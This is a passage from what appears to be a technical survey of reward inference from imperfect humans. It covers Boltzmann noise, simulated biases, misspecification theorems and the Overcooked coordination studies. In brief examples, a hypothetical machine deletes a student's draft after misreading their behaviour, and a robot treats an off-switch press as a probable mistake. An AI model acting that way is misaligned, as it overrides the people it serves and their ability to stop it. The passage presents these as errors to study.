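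Assuming too high a β did much more harm than assuming too low a one. Suppose someone picks an option that is 1 unit worse than the best. If the robot assumes β = 1, the true reward function gives this choice a probability of at most 0.37. At β = 10, the limit is 0.00005, so a single slip can almost rule out the truth. If the person never slips, the true reward function always gives their choice at least the probability it would have by chance, so a low β mainly makes learning slower. (Ghosal and colleagues claim more, that the true reward function is then always a most probable one. Their proof leaves out the denominator of the choice rule, and a reward function with larger gaps between the options can fit better.)

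They conclude that an unsure designer should choose a low β. This is reasonable for a robot that is only learning, but it can backfire when the robot has to decide whether to obey. In the old-papers example, the robot obeyed the off switch at β = 1 but treated the press as a probable mistake at β = 0.2.

β also affects which kind of feedback a robot should ask for. In simulations that assumed people never make mistakes, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were the best feedback at first and comparisons were better for fine-tuning later. Ghosal and colleagues found that when people are very noisy, a robot learns more from a comparison than from a demonstration, even if β is the same for both. A demonstrator chooses among all possible trajectories, and a noisy one will often choose a trajectory that reveals little. For a comparison, the robot can pick two options that test what it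 is uncertain about.

Seven people then gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions, using controls that made precise demonstrations difficult. For each reward function, the researchers estimated β from the feedback on the other four. Using these estimates improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the robot chose which kind of feedback to request. The study is small, and its participants pursued assigned goals, so a β estimated this way may not describe how carefully people pursue their own goals.

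Fitting β keeps the exponential rule, so it can correct for how noisy people are, but Ghosal and colleagues found with simulated biases that it only sometimes corrects for systematic errors. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposes letting β vary with the state, since people handle some situations better than others. The probability of a trajectory is then proportional to exp(sum of β(s) r(s) over its states), which is still an exponential rule. But only the product β(s) r(s) affects behaviour, so a researcher cannot tell from one person's choices whether they are clumsy in a state or indifferent to what happens there. The method therefore needs data from several people who share a goal but differ in skill. Lerner did not complete the planned experiments, and reports only that the method seemed to recover the right values from simulated agents on a small grid.

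Suppose a driver steers badly in fog, so β is low in foggy states. The formula then shrinks the penalty for a crash in fog, wherever the driver makes the decision. A driver choosing between two roads in sunshine would therefore worry less about crashing on the foggy one, although someone who knows they drive badly in fog has good reason to avoid it. Applying β(s) to the values of the actions available in each state would confine the noise to decisions made in the fog.

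A person's β may also change with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still discovering what they like. It keeps β fixed and lets the person's estimate of the reward improve, but notes that an increasing β could represent someone who experiments less over time.

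## Experiments with simulated biased people

Changing β changes how often the Boltzmann-rational human makes mistakes, but the mistakes stay random. Many real human mistakes are systematic. For example, people put off dull tasks, underestimate how long work will take and act on outdated beliefs. Researchers have mostly studied what happens when a machine treats such errors as noise by programming a simulated person with a known reward function and a known bias, then checking what the machine infers.

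### The paper that Alice put off

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A machine could predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what they value.

In a 2017 post, *Model Misspecification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Steinhardt and Evans worked through an example of procrastination. Alice has nine days to write a paper. Writing it takes 1 unit of effort, and she later receives a reward R, minus a tiny penalty for each day of delay. She waits eight days and writes it on the ninth. A perfectly rational person would write it on the first day if R was worth the effort, and otherwise not at all.

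Hyperbolic discounting can explain what Alice does. In this model, people divide the value of an outcome d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures their impatience. With k = 1, someone takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Suppose Alice has k = 1 and receives R = 2.5 the day after she does the work. Writing today is worth 2.5/2 − 1 = 0.25 to her, and writing tomorrow is worth 2.5/3 − 1/2 = 0.33, so she waits. She faces the same comparison each day and keeps waiting until the ninth day, when she can no longer postpone the work and writes because 0.25 is better than nothing.

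Now suppose a machine models Alice as Boltzmann-rational with β = 2 and considers two hypotheses, R = 2.5 and R = 0.

1. If R is 2.5, waiting costs almost nothing before the deadline because she can still write the paper later. The rule therefore gives waiting a probability of about one half.
2. If R is 0, waiting saves her a unit of effort, and the rule gives it a probability of 0.88.
3. Each day of waiting multiplies the odds that she doesn't care by 1.76. The odds reach 30 to 1 after six days and 93 to 1 after eight.
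4. Writing the paper on the ninth day divides the odds by 8. The machine still thinks it about 12 times more likely that she never cared about the paper she has just finished.

The machine that Steinhardt and Evans simulated also had to estimate how noisy Alice's choices were. After six days, it assigned a very high probability to the paper being worth less to her than the effort. When she finished the paper, the machine attributed the whole sequence to noise, and its average estimate of R returned to roughly where it had started. A second machine, which allowed for hyperbolic discounting, never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

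Checking predictions may not expose an error about what a person wants. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does boring work for 99 days to achieve something on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring work will predict 99 percent of their days correctly, and could easily be more accurate than a model that has the right goal but gets some details wrong.

Evans and colleagues kept the exponential rule but changed the values in the exponent to include discounting and false beliefs. They had the machine infer these together with the person's preferences and noise level. In their example, someone sets off for a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop and goes in, although another branch of the shop was closer to where they started. A "naive" discounter would do this because they don't foresee the temptation, while a "sophisticated" discounter foresees it and takes a longer route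 that avoids the shop.

After observing one person end up at the donut shop twice and take the long way to the café once, the machine assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café. When its model of the person left out discounting, it inferred a preference for donuts and treated the café trip as noise. Evans and colleagues showed the same trips to 50 people, and 54 percent thought the person preferred the café. That is close to an even split, and the comparison measures only whether the machine agrees with human observers, who may be wrong.

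### When a known bias helps

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared eight departures from rationality, one of which was Boltzmann noise. A rational planner computes the value of a state as

V(s) = max over actions a of the sum over next states s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × (r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)).

Each simulated person gets one part of this calculation wrong.

| Part changed | Simulated biases |
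|---|---|
| Taking the maximum | Boltzmann noise |
| Probabilities of outcomes | Illusion of control; optimism or pessimism |
| Rewards | Giving losses a different weight from gains, and large amounts less than their full weight |
| Adding up rewards | Caring about the most intense moment instead of the total |
| Discounting | Planning only a few steps ahead; discounting too steeply; hyperbolic discounting |

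Chan and colleagues used 20 randomly generated decision problems with ten states each, a five-by-five grid with a hole and two rewards, and an environment in which a car merges into traffic. They scored each robot by the probability it assigned to the true reward function.

When the robot knew exactly which bias a person had, many biased people were easier to learn from than a rational person, which the researchers had not expected. In the driving experiment, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars however much they cared about speed. The robot therefore learned almost nothing, and the geometric mean of the probability it gave to the true reward function, out of four candidates, was 25 percent. A driver who planned only three steps ahead overtook by going off the road if they cared enough about speed, and the mean rose to 50 percent.

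In the random problems, with 30 steps of behaviour to learn from, seven of the eight departures from perfect rationality made inference easier at their best setting. The exception was the distorted view of gains and losses. Optimism helped most, and Boltzmann noise with β = 10 came third. This comparison favours the biased people, because Chan and colleagues tried several degrees of each bias and picked the most informative, and many other degrees made inference harder.

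They also prove that a Boltzmann-rational person can be more informative than a rational one. Suppose one option is worth 1, 2 or 3 and the other is worth nothing. A rational person always takes the first option, so a robot can't tell which of the three values it has. At β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational person takes it 73, 88 or 95 percent of the time, so a robot that knows β can work out the value by observing enough choices.

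Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task. This resembles the teaching in assistance games, where a person gives up some reward to make their goals clearer.

### A reward beyond the horizon

Chan and colleagues also tested a robot that did not know about the bias. When it used a Boltzmann model with β = 10 for every simulated person, its inferences became far worse, and this decline was much larger than the differences between biases. The robot could do worse than if it had ignored the person and kept its prior.

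One example uses a short-sighted person on a grid who can see at most four steps ahead. The person notices the reward at the bottom but not the one at the top, so they go to the bottom. A Boltzmann-rational person would do that only if the top reward was not much better.

In a simplified version, a reward worth 1 lies three steps to the left and a reward worth 4 lies six steps to the right. The person looks only four steps ahead, so they see only the left-hand reward and walk away from the better one. The robot knows the left-hand reward is worth 1 and has to work out whether the other is worth 4 or nothing.

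| Robot's model of the person | Odds that the far reward is worthless multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational, β = 10 | about 10 trillion |
| Boltzmann-rational, β = 1 | 15 |
| Looks four steps ahead | 1 |

The robot with the correct model learns nothing about the far reward, because the person would have gone left either way, but the robot with β = 10 becomes practically certain that the person doesn't want that reward, even though they never saw it. This high β probably caused part of the damage in the experiments, since Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β is much more harmful than underestimating it. But a lower β only delays the error. At β = 1, three such trips bring the odds that the person doesn't want the far reward to about 3,700 to 1.

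The robot's model of the bias does not have to be exact. In the simplified version, a robot that assumes the person looks three or five steps ahead also learns nothing false, because the far reward is six steps away. Chan and colleagues found that, in many cases, a robot that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong degree did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. A robot also did better when it mistook one kind of short-sightedness in the person for another, confusing planning only a few steps ahead with discounting future rewards too steeply.

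### False beliefs about the controls

Some people plan well but misunderstand how their actions affect the world. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, simulated a user whose "left" button moves them down. When this user wants to go left, they press the button and move down the grid. A robot that assumes the user understands the controls concludes that they wanted to go down.

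Reddy and colleagues keep the exponential rule and the soft values of maximum causal entropy, but compute the values from the transitions the user expects. They first observe the user attempting tasks with known rewards and find the beliefs that make the user's actions most probable. They then use those beliefs to interpret behaviour when the reward is unknown. One practice task is not enough, because the belief that every button leads straight to the target would explain almost any attempt at it. With many targets, the same beliefs have to explain button presses aimed at different targets.

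In a simulation with scrambled buttons, standard maximum causal entropy IRL failed to learn the user's rewards, but the same algorithm succeeded when given the learned model of the user's beliefs. In another simulation, the user steered as if objects had no inertia, overshooting the target and swinging back. The method recovered this belief from the user's actions.

Reddy and colleagues also tested the idea on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each person played 45 rounds with help and 45 without. According to the fitted model, people played as if the game ran more slowly than it did. For each button press, the assistant calculated where the craft would have gone in the slower game, then chose the action that would bring the real craft closest to that position.

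With help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often, and both differences were significant. Their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. Each player's assistant relied on data from earlier players, and fitting a model afterwards to the player's own unassisted rounds produced the same model. This is good evidence that people shared a systematic error.

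The improvement is weaker evidence that the players' error was a false belief about the physics. The assistant cut the craft's average speed by 30 percent, and someone who understands the physics perfectly but reacts too slowly would also play better in a slower game. The study did not compare the assistant with one that only slowed the craft down. It also did not test whether the method can infer what real people want, since everyone was told to land between the flags.

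### Learning the bias from data

All these remedies require someone to guess the kind of mistake in advance, and a wrong guess can cause harm. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who allows two weeks for a paper, starts a month early and still misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A machine that wrongly attributes this behaviour to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that they can write it again.

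Shah and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to imitate the person's whole planning process, whatever its biases. The network takes a map and a reward function and predicts the person's actions. Once the network is trained, the machine can search for the reward function that makes the network's predictions match what the person did on a new map.

Behaviour alone cannot reveal a person's rewards and biases, because any behaviour fits any reward function given a suitable bias. For example, someone who maximises a reward acts the same as someone who minimises its negative. Shah and colleagues therefore tested two methods that make extra assumptions. The first is given the person's rewards on 7,000 maps and has to infer them on another 1,000. The second is given no rewards but assumes the person is close to optimal, so its network is first trained to imitate a perfect planner and then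 adapted to the person. Both methods also assume that the person plans the same way on every map.

The simulated people moved around 14-by-14 grids. They included an optimal planner, naive and sophisticated discounters, a short-sighted planner, and planners who overestimated or underestimated the chance that their moves would work. Each came with and without Boltzmann noise. The table shows the share of the maximum reward that a robot earned by planning with the rewards it had inferred. In the first two columns of results, the network imitated an assumed person instead of the real one.

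| Simulated person | Assumed optimal | Assumed Boltzmann | Learned, some rewards known | Learned, assumed near-optimal | Exact optimal planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 67% | 80% | 90% | 86% | 72% |
| Optimal | 87% | 74% | 87% | 89% | 98% |
| Naive discounter | 86% | 74% | 91% | 88% | 96% |
| Naive discounter with noise | 53% | 77% | 99% | 76% | 48% |
| Boltzmann-rational | 9% | 91% | 91% | 91% | 9% |

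Learning the bias beat both fixed assumptions on average, but Shah and colleagues call their findings mixed because the network is only an approximate planner. In the last column, they replaced it with an exact calculation that assumes an optimal person. When the person was in fact optimal, this raised the result from under 90 to 98 percent. It also beat both learning methods for every biased person without noise, even though it wrongly assumed those people were optimal. These rows fit their conclusion that approximation lowers performance more than learning the bias raises it.

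It does not fit the noisy people, for whom the exact planner often did very badly. The test did not include an exact planner that assumes Boltzmann noise, which a designer would probably use in such a small grid. Errors also did little harm in this test, because a robot could earn nearly the maximum by finding the best square and staying there. A biased person who eventually reaches that square reveals its location, even if the robot misunderstands how they got there.

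The noisy versions also support Chan and colleagues' first finding. For five of the six planners, the machine did better with the noisy version than with the noiseless one when it had learned from known rewards.

### Choosing the bias and its size

Chan and colleagues give two reasons for using simulated people. A researcher cannot assign a real person a bias, since real people have several at once, including some that nobody has discovered. A researcher also cannot look up a real person's reward function to check the robot's estimate of it. If the researcher infers the reward function from what the person does or says, a wrong assumption about the person's biases could distort both the robot's estimate and the one used to check it.

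A simulation can therefore show that an error is possible and trace its cause, but the size of the error depends on the experimenter's choices. In the myopia example, the far reward would have caused no error if it had been four steps away. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that even a tiny bias can produce an arbitrarily large error if it is chosen adversarially. Statistical significance does not help much, because a program can generate as much behaviour as the experimenter wants. Chan and colleagues' main test had over 800,000 degrees of freedom, enough to make a negligible difference significant.

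The model of the bias can also determine which biases look easy to detect. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,000 drivers who overlook certain objects, such as ice, traffic cones or parked cars. Their method recovered a tendency to ignore cones more accurately than a tendency to ignore parked cars. In their model, drivers pay attention to whatever matters for the outcome, and the penalty for hitting a parked car is ten times that for hitting a cone, so this attention outweighs the bias to ignore parked cars. How hard it is to identify this bias in real drivers depends on whether their attention works the same way.

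In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on simulated biased preferences. They used questions that lead people into known reasoning errors and, for each question, created three comparisons that favoured the biased answer and one that favoured the correct answer. Before this training, the model answered correctly 42 percent of the time. Training with any of four fixed values of β reduced this to about 2 percent.

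No fixed β could have helped, because changing it only rescales the scores. The biased answer still scores higher when three comparisons favor it and one favors the correct answer. Horter and colleagues instead gave each comparison its own β and set it low when a second language model judged that the preferred answer reflected a bias. The correct answer then scores higher if its comparison has more than three times the β of each of the others. With this change, the trained model was right 68 percent of the time.

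Most of the improvement came from the judge. For the 21 kinds of bias that the judge recognised more than 85 percent of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four kinds it recognised less than 55 percent of the time, accuracy rose by at most one point. Accuracy also depended on the ratio of votes, with the trained model right 54 percent of the time when there were five biased votes to one and 83 percent when the numbers were equal. Horter and colleagues chose these ratios themselves, so the results do not show how much the method would help with real annotators.

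## Theorems on which errors in the human model are harmless

A theorem can cover every reward function at once, whereas a simulation tests one bias in one environment. Several groups have tried to prove how wrong a human model can be before a machine using it infers the wrong goals. Some of their results are discouraging and others fairly encouraging, mostly because the groups made different assumptions about what the machine already knows.

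### Goals and ways of pursuing them

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives the most pessimistic result and makes the fewest assumptions. It describes a person as a reward function plus a planner, which is whatever process turns the reward function into behaviour. A machine that watches for long enough can learn the person's whole policy, but it must then work out which reward function and which planner produced it.

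Suppose someone takes tea every morning, whatever else is available. Three very different people would do this:

- A rational person gives tea a reward of 1 and everything else 0, and picks the highest reward.
- An anti-rational person gives tea a reward of −1 and everything else 0, and picks the lowest.
- An indifferent person gives everything a reward of 0 and takes tea out of a habit that no reward could change.

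A rational person who likes tea and an anti-rational person who dislikes it both choose tea every morning, so an assistant can't learn from watching them whether to bring the tea or hide it. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the same ambiguity extends to every reward function, since each one fits the person's behavior under some assumption about how the person makes choices. This is why Shah and colleagues needed extra assumptions to learn biases from data. Playing safe does not help much, because whatever the assistant does, some reward function that fits the evidence gives it at least half the largest possible regret.

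Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation is not enough to choose between pairs of planner and reward function that fit a person's behavior equally well. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair.

1. Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy itself.
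2. A programmer can build each of the three explanations above from the policy with a few extra lines. All three are therefore close to the shortest possible.
3. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function leaves behaviour unchanged and adds almost no length. Even the true explanation therefore has an opposite that is about as simple.

The proofs assume a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the true explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is longer than the three simple ones, because it has to include facts such as how strongly an irrelevant number sways what someone will pay for chocolate. The third step doesn't depend on this conjecture, and that step alone shows that simplicity can't distinguish a goal from its opposite.

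People judge one another's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that do not come from observation alone, and they call these normative assumptions. The Boltzmann rule with a positive β is one, and it excludes the anti-rational tea-drinker by assumption. The other theorems in this area concern how far from the truth such an assumption can be.

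### What each model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2022) define a harmless error precisely in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The machine assumes a human model f, but the person follows g. With unlimited data, the machine settles on a reward function that would produce the person's actual policy under f. The model f is robust to g if this reward function is equivalent to the true one, whatever the true one is. The definition also requires that the machine infer an equivalent reward function when the person does follow f, and that any policy g produces is one f could produce under some reward function.

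Skalse and Abate use two standards for whether two reward functions are equivalent. The weaker standard requires them to have the same best policies. The stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order, which matters when a machine cannot find the best policy and has to choose among worse ones.

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
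|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | Any that leave the best actions the most likely and every action possible | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but without a simple description | A wrong weight on entropy |
| Perfectly rational | None | None, and the ranking can be wrong even if the model is right |

The Boltzmann-rational model tolerates the errors listed in its entries and no others. "Best" means highest in long-run value, the Q\* in Ramachandran and Amir's rule.

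The error in this example is harmless by the weaker standard. A person values tea at 2, coffee at 1 and milk at 0. The milk stands next to the teapot, so the person takes tea 60 percent of the time, milk 30 percent and coffee 10 percent. No Boltzmann-rational person with these values would take milk more often than coffee. A machine that assumes β = 1 infers that tea is worth 0.69 more than milk and 1.79 more than coffee. Both differences are wrong, but the machine still correctly serves tea. The error becomes harmful when the tea runs out, because the machine then serves milk instead of coffee.

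The Boltzmann model is not robust to errors like that of Alice, who put off her paper for eight days. She usually waited, although writing at once would have been better. The short-sighted walker who turned away from the larger reward made the same kind of error. Such systematic errors change which action is most likely, and no choice of β can correct for them.

For the whole ranking, β can be wrong by any amount and can even depend on the person's reward function, since someone may be more careful when they have more to lose. But β has to be the same in every state, so a driver who steers worse in fog breaks the condition. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the weight on entropy in the causal-entropy model can also be wrong by any amount and depend on the reward function.

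The perfectly rational model is fragile because it treats the actions a person takes as the complete set of best actions. If two roads home are equally good and the person only ever uses one, the machine concludes that the other is worse. The causal-entropy model does better, but it adds a bonus for having options, so a person who follows it can prefer an inferior action. A machine that uses this model can therefore misread someone who is exactly Boltzmann-rational.

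### Wrong discount factors and wrong dynamics

Skalse and Abate prove that, under both standards of equivalence, none of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong idea of what the person thinks their actions will do. Suppose someone with β = 1 discounts the future by a factor of 0.9 per day and can have either a small treat worth 1 today or a better one worth 2 in ten days. The later treat is worth 2 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.70 to them now, so they take the small one 58 percent of the time.

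To fit the same choices, a machine that assumes a discount factor of 0.99 needs a value v with v × 0.99¹⁰ = 0.70, which gives v = 0.77. It then predicts this person's choices perfectly, and in this situation it would also recommend the right treat. But when both treats are available today, it serves the small one, although the person values the other twice as much. Observing the original choice a thousand more times would only make the machine more certain of 0.77.

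The 2022 theorems require exactly the right best policies or exactly the right ranking of policies, and Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give nearly correct results. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) tested this by measuring the distance between two reward functions, which is 0 if they rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite ways. If the distance is small, a machine acting on one reward function is guaranteed to lose little reward under the other, relative to the gap between the best and worst policies.

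One theorem shows that any error in the discount factor, however small, rules out a guarantee that the learned reward function is less than a distance of 0.5 from the true one. An ordinary reward function is also 0.5 from one that is zero everywhere, so a guarantee of 0.5 is useless.

The proof uses rewards that cancel, as in the example of the kitchen door that earned five units when pushed. Someone can walk home directly or through a park. Suppose we add 0.91x to the reward for entering the park and subtract x from the reward for leaving it one step later. At a discount factor of 0.91, the two changes cancel for any x, so nobody can infer x from the person's behaviour. At 0.90, they add 0.01x to the value of the park route. If x is 100, that is a full unit, which may be enough to reverse the choice. If the error in the discount factor is ten times smaller, x must be ten times larger to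 have the same effect, but the theorem allows rewards of any size.

Wrong dynamics in the human model have a similar effect. In a version of Skalse and Abate's example, a person who tries to step right on a slippery floor is equally likely to land directly to the right or on either of the two right-hand diagonals. One reward function gives 1 for all three results. Another gives −1 for the straight step and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so a person who expects the floor to be slippery behaves the same way under either. A machine that models this person as expecting a dry floor will infer that a straight step is worth 1 when it may be worth −1.

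In the 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate also examine small errors in the behaviour itself, whatever their cause. If someone with β = 1 prefers the left door by 0.01, they use it 50.25 percent of the time. A slight habit of turning right could reduce this to 49.75 percent, and the machine would then infer the opposite preference. They prove that every human model in which behaviour changes continuously with reward has this weakness, including the Boltzmann model. Restricting reward functions to a fixed size does not help, because the size can come from parts of the reward that cancel out.

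These are worst-case results, so one bad reward function is enough to break a guarantee. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that the discount theorem may fail if the machine knows more about the reward function. For example, if only one transition carries reward, the discount factor does not affect which policies are best. The difficulty is making sure that the machine still considers the true reward function.

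### A construction and a bound

Hong and Bhatia, with Anca Dragan, obtained a pessimistic and an optimistic theorem in the same paper. Their pessimistic theorem concerns continuous actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. Given any set of observed actions, they construct a person whose policy is almost identical to the machine's model in every state and for every reward function. The difference is that, under the true reward function, this person is unusually likely to choose from tiny intervals around exactly the actions in the data. The intervals can be so narrow that they barely change the policy overall, yet they make the true reward function the best explanation of the data for anyone who knows about them. The machine doesn't, and its estimate can be off by half the range of possible values. (The paper states the bound for squared distance, where the factor of one half is too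 large if the machine's estimate lies in the middle of the range.)

A person would behave like this only by design, because their oddities have to match data that the machine has not yet collected. Hong and Bhatia consider the construction unlikely in practice and look for conditions that rule it out.

Their optimistic theorem assumes that the data single out one best value of the reward parameters θ. It also assumes that the log-probability of each action, as a function of θ, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. If θ̂ is the machine's estimate, the bound is

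average of ‖θ̂ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) × D,

where D measures the error in the human model. It is the average, over the person's own actions, of the logarithm of the true probability divided by the assumed one. With unlimited data, a short argument gives the bound.

1. The machine picks the θ̂ at which its model gives the person's actions the highest average log-probability.
2. Because of the curvature, the average at the true θ is lower than this peak by at least (c/2)‖θ̂ − θ‖².
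3. No model can give the person's actions a higher average log-probability than the person's own policy does, and at the true θ the machine's model falls short of that by exactly D. The drop from the peak is therefore at most D.

So a better human model gives a tighter bound on the error in the reward. For two biases, a wrong discount factor and false beliefs about dynamics, Hong and Bhatia show that D is at most proportional to the size of the bias, but the constants are large. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, their formula bounds D only by 8.9, while a machine that assumed the person acted completely at random would have a D of at most 1.4. The formula guarantees that the error vanishes along with the bias, but not that it is small for a realistic bias.

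The curvature condition can also fail for ordinary people. Hong and Bhatia describe a three-by-three grid in which going up is the best action when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Going up is therefore evidence for two separate ranges of θ, and a small error in the model could move the estimate from one to the other.

Hong and Bhatia checked the relationship between error in the human model and error in the inferred reward with ten people who played Lunar Lander. The unknown reward parameter was the horizontal position of the landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and Bhatia trained a network to imitate the pooled flights and treated it as the true human. The machine's human model was a mixture of this network and a near-perfect pilot. As the network's share of the mixture grew, the error in the inferred position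 fell without sudden jumps.

This result is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. The machine had to infer only one number, and the error had to become small at the end because the model was then the same network that produced the data. Still, the result shows that a real, systematic human error does not always lead to the catastrophe in the pessimistic theorem.

### More data and other kinds of evidence

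*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) examines which errors disappear as a machine collects more data. The machine chooses the environments in which a person demonstrates a task, for instance by changing the friction of an object. If the person follows the causal-entropy model and the machine knows β, the loss from acting on the inferred reward in any of these environments is guaranteed to fall roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. If the machine assumes the wrong β, or the person otherwise departs from the model, the guarantee includes an additional error proportional to the person's suboptimality.

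Skalse and Abate's theorem that a wrong β preserves the ranking of policies assumes unlimited data. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that in simulations with few demonstrations, a wrong β did affect learning, and slightly underestimating the person's rationality was better than overestimating it. Ghosal and colleagues had found the same. β also matters in the off-switch game, where the robot weighs the person's decision against its own prior belief.

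A person who is still learning makes errors that fade with time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* proves what a machine can infer from two types of learner. The first is a "no-regret" learner, whose average loss compared with always taking the best action shrinks to zero. A machine can do almost as well as this learner by copying their latest action. But it may never learn how good the other actions are, because someone who has settled on the best action stops giving evidence about the others.

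The second type of learner follows the Boltzmann rule with a known β, using estimates of the rewards that improve over time. The learner keeps trying worse options at rates that depend on their value, so the machine can recover all the rewards from how often the learner chooses each option, provided the machine knows their sum. The noise is useful here, as it was in Chan and colleagues' comparison of biased people.

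*Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) compares two errors in the machine's model of a learner. Wrong assumptions about the learner's initial beliefs did the most damage early on and generally did less as observations accumulated. Using the wrong formula to convert choice probabilities back into values left an error even when the machine knew those probabilities exactly.

Some biases cannot be detected from behaviour alone. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who tries different options and misperceives the results. Suppose one restaurant serves a good meal 80 percent of the time and another 50 percent. The diner remembers a good meal as good 90 percent of the time, but also remembers 30 percent of bad meals as good. To this diner, the restaurants seem to serve good meals 78 and 60 percent of the time. The paper proves that the diner makes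 every sequence of choices with the same probability as an unbiased diner would if those were the true rates. A machine that sees only the choices therefore cannot tell the two diners apart.

In this example the confusion does not change the ranking, since the better restaurant still seems better. That holds whenever the diner is more likely to remember a good meal as good than to remember a bad meal as good. If the diner were more likely to remember the bad meal as good, the ranking would be reversed and the machine could not detect it, as with the anti-rational tea-drinker.

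Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the person already believes. A diner who is convinced that a restaurant is good dismisses its bad meals, and Biechy and colleagues prove that such a person has some chance of staying with an inferior option forever. They also prove that a machine can detect this bias by making the favoured option fail many times in a row, then observing whether the person switches, as an unbiased person would. The person must be confident in the option beforehand, and the basic test also forces them to keep choosing it while it fails. The test may not detect a bias that doesn't depend on beliefs. An assistant would need a good reason to make someone's real choices turn out badly, though a simulated choice might serve the same purpose.

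A machine can also infer rewards without a choice rule. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume only a limit on how much reward each of several people loses through their mistakes. Each person's behaviour rules out the reward functions under which they would have lost more than their limit. Kim and colleagues construct cases in which this method comes arbitrarily close to the right answer while maximum-entropy IRL keeps a fixed error. The method requires the limits to be correct. It also needs a further rule for choosing among the remaining reward functions, which always include constant ones because nobody can lose reward under them.

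### Why the theorems disagree

The optimistic and pessimistic theorems can both be true of the same person. In the two-treat example, the value of the later treat was the only unknown. If the machine assumes a discount factor of 0.91 instead of the true 0.90, it infers a value of 1.79 instead of 2 and still ranks the two treats correctly. The error in the inferred value shrinks smoothly with the error in the discount factor, as we would expect from Hong and Bhatia's theorem.

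If the machine also has to infer a reward for every step, it can add and subtract a hundred units of reward without changing the behaviour it predicts. Hong and Bhatia rule this out by assuming that only one value of θ fits the data best. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real problems, and that Hong and Bhatia leave open whether the curvature condition usually holds.

The two groups also measure errors differently. When the machine infers a preference of 0.01 for the wrong door, the squared error in θ is only 0.0004. By Skalse and Abate's measure, the error is the maximum possible, because the machine ranks the worse door higher. The squared error seems the better guide if the person hardly cares which door they use. But β is confounded with the scale of the reward, so someone who chooses almost at random may care a great deal and be choosing carelessly. In that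 case, the reversed preference is a serious mistake.

A designer can move towards the optimistic case by letting the machine consider fewer reward functions, but only if the true one is still included. Otherwise the machine repeats the error of the robot that could not represent a preference for medium heat. Observing the person in a second situation is safer. If the person chose between the two treats when both were available today, the machine that assumed 0.99 would predict that they take the better one 44 percent of the time. They would actually take it 73 percent of the time, and the gap would reveal an error in the model.

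## Tests with real people in Overcooked and Minecraft

The most direct way to find errors in a human model is to compare its predictions with what people do. Video games suit this because an experimenter can tell the players what goal to pursue. If the model still predicts badly, the likely cause is its account of how people choose rather than a wrong assumption about their goal.

### Cooking with a partner

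Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it, which earns each of them 20 points. There are five kitchens, including one so cramped that the cooks keep bumping into each other and one where neither cook can finish a soup alone.

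Carroll and colleagues tested whether a program that practises only with copies of itself can cook with people in Overcooked. This method, called self-play, had worked very well in competitive games such as Go, where an opponent's mistake can only help the program. When two players share a score, one player's mistake hurts both, especially if the other's plan relied on them not making it. In one example, the best plan is for the person to fetch an onion while the program serves the finished soup. The person is visibly heading for a dish to serve the soup themselves, but the program plans as though they will turn round, so it goes for a dish too.

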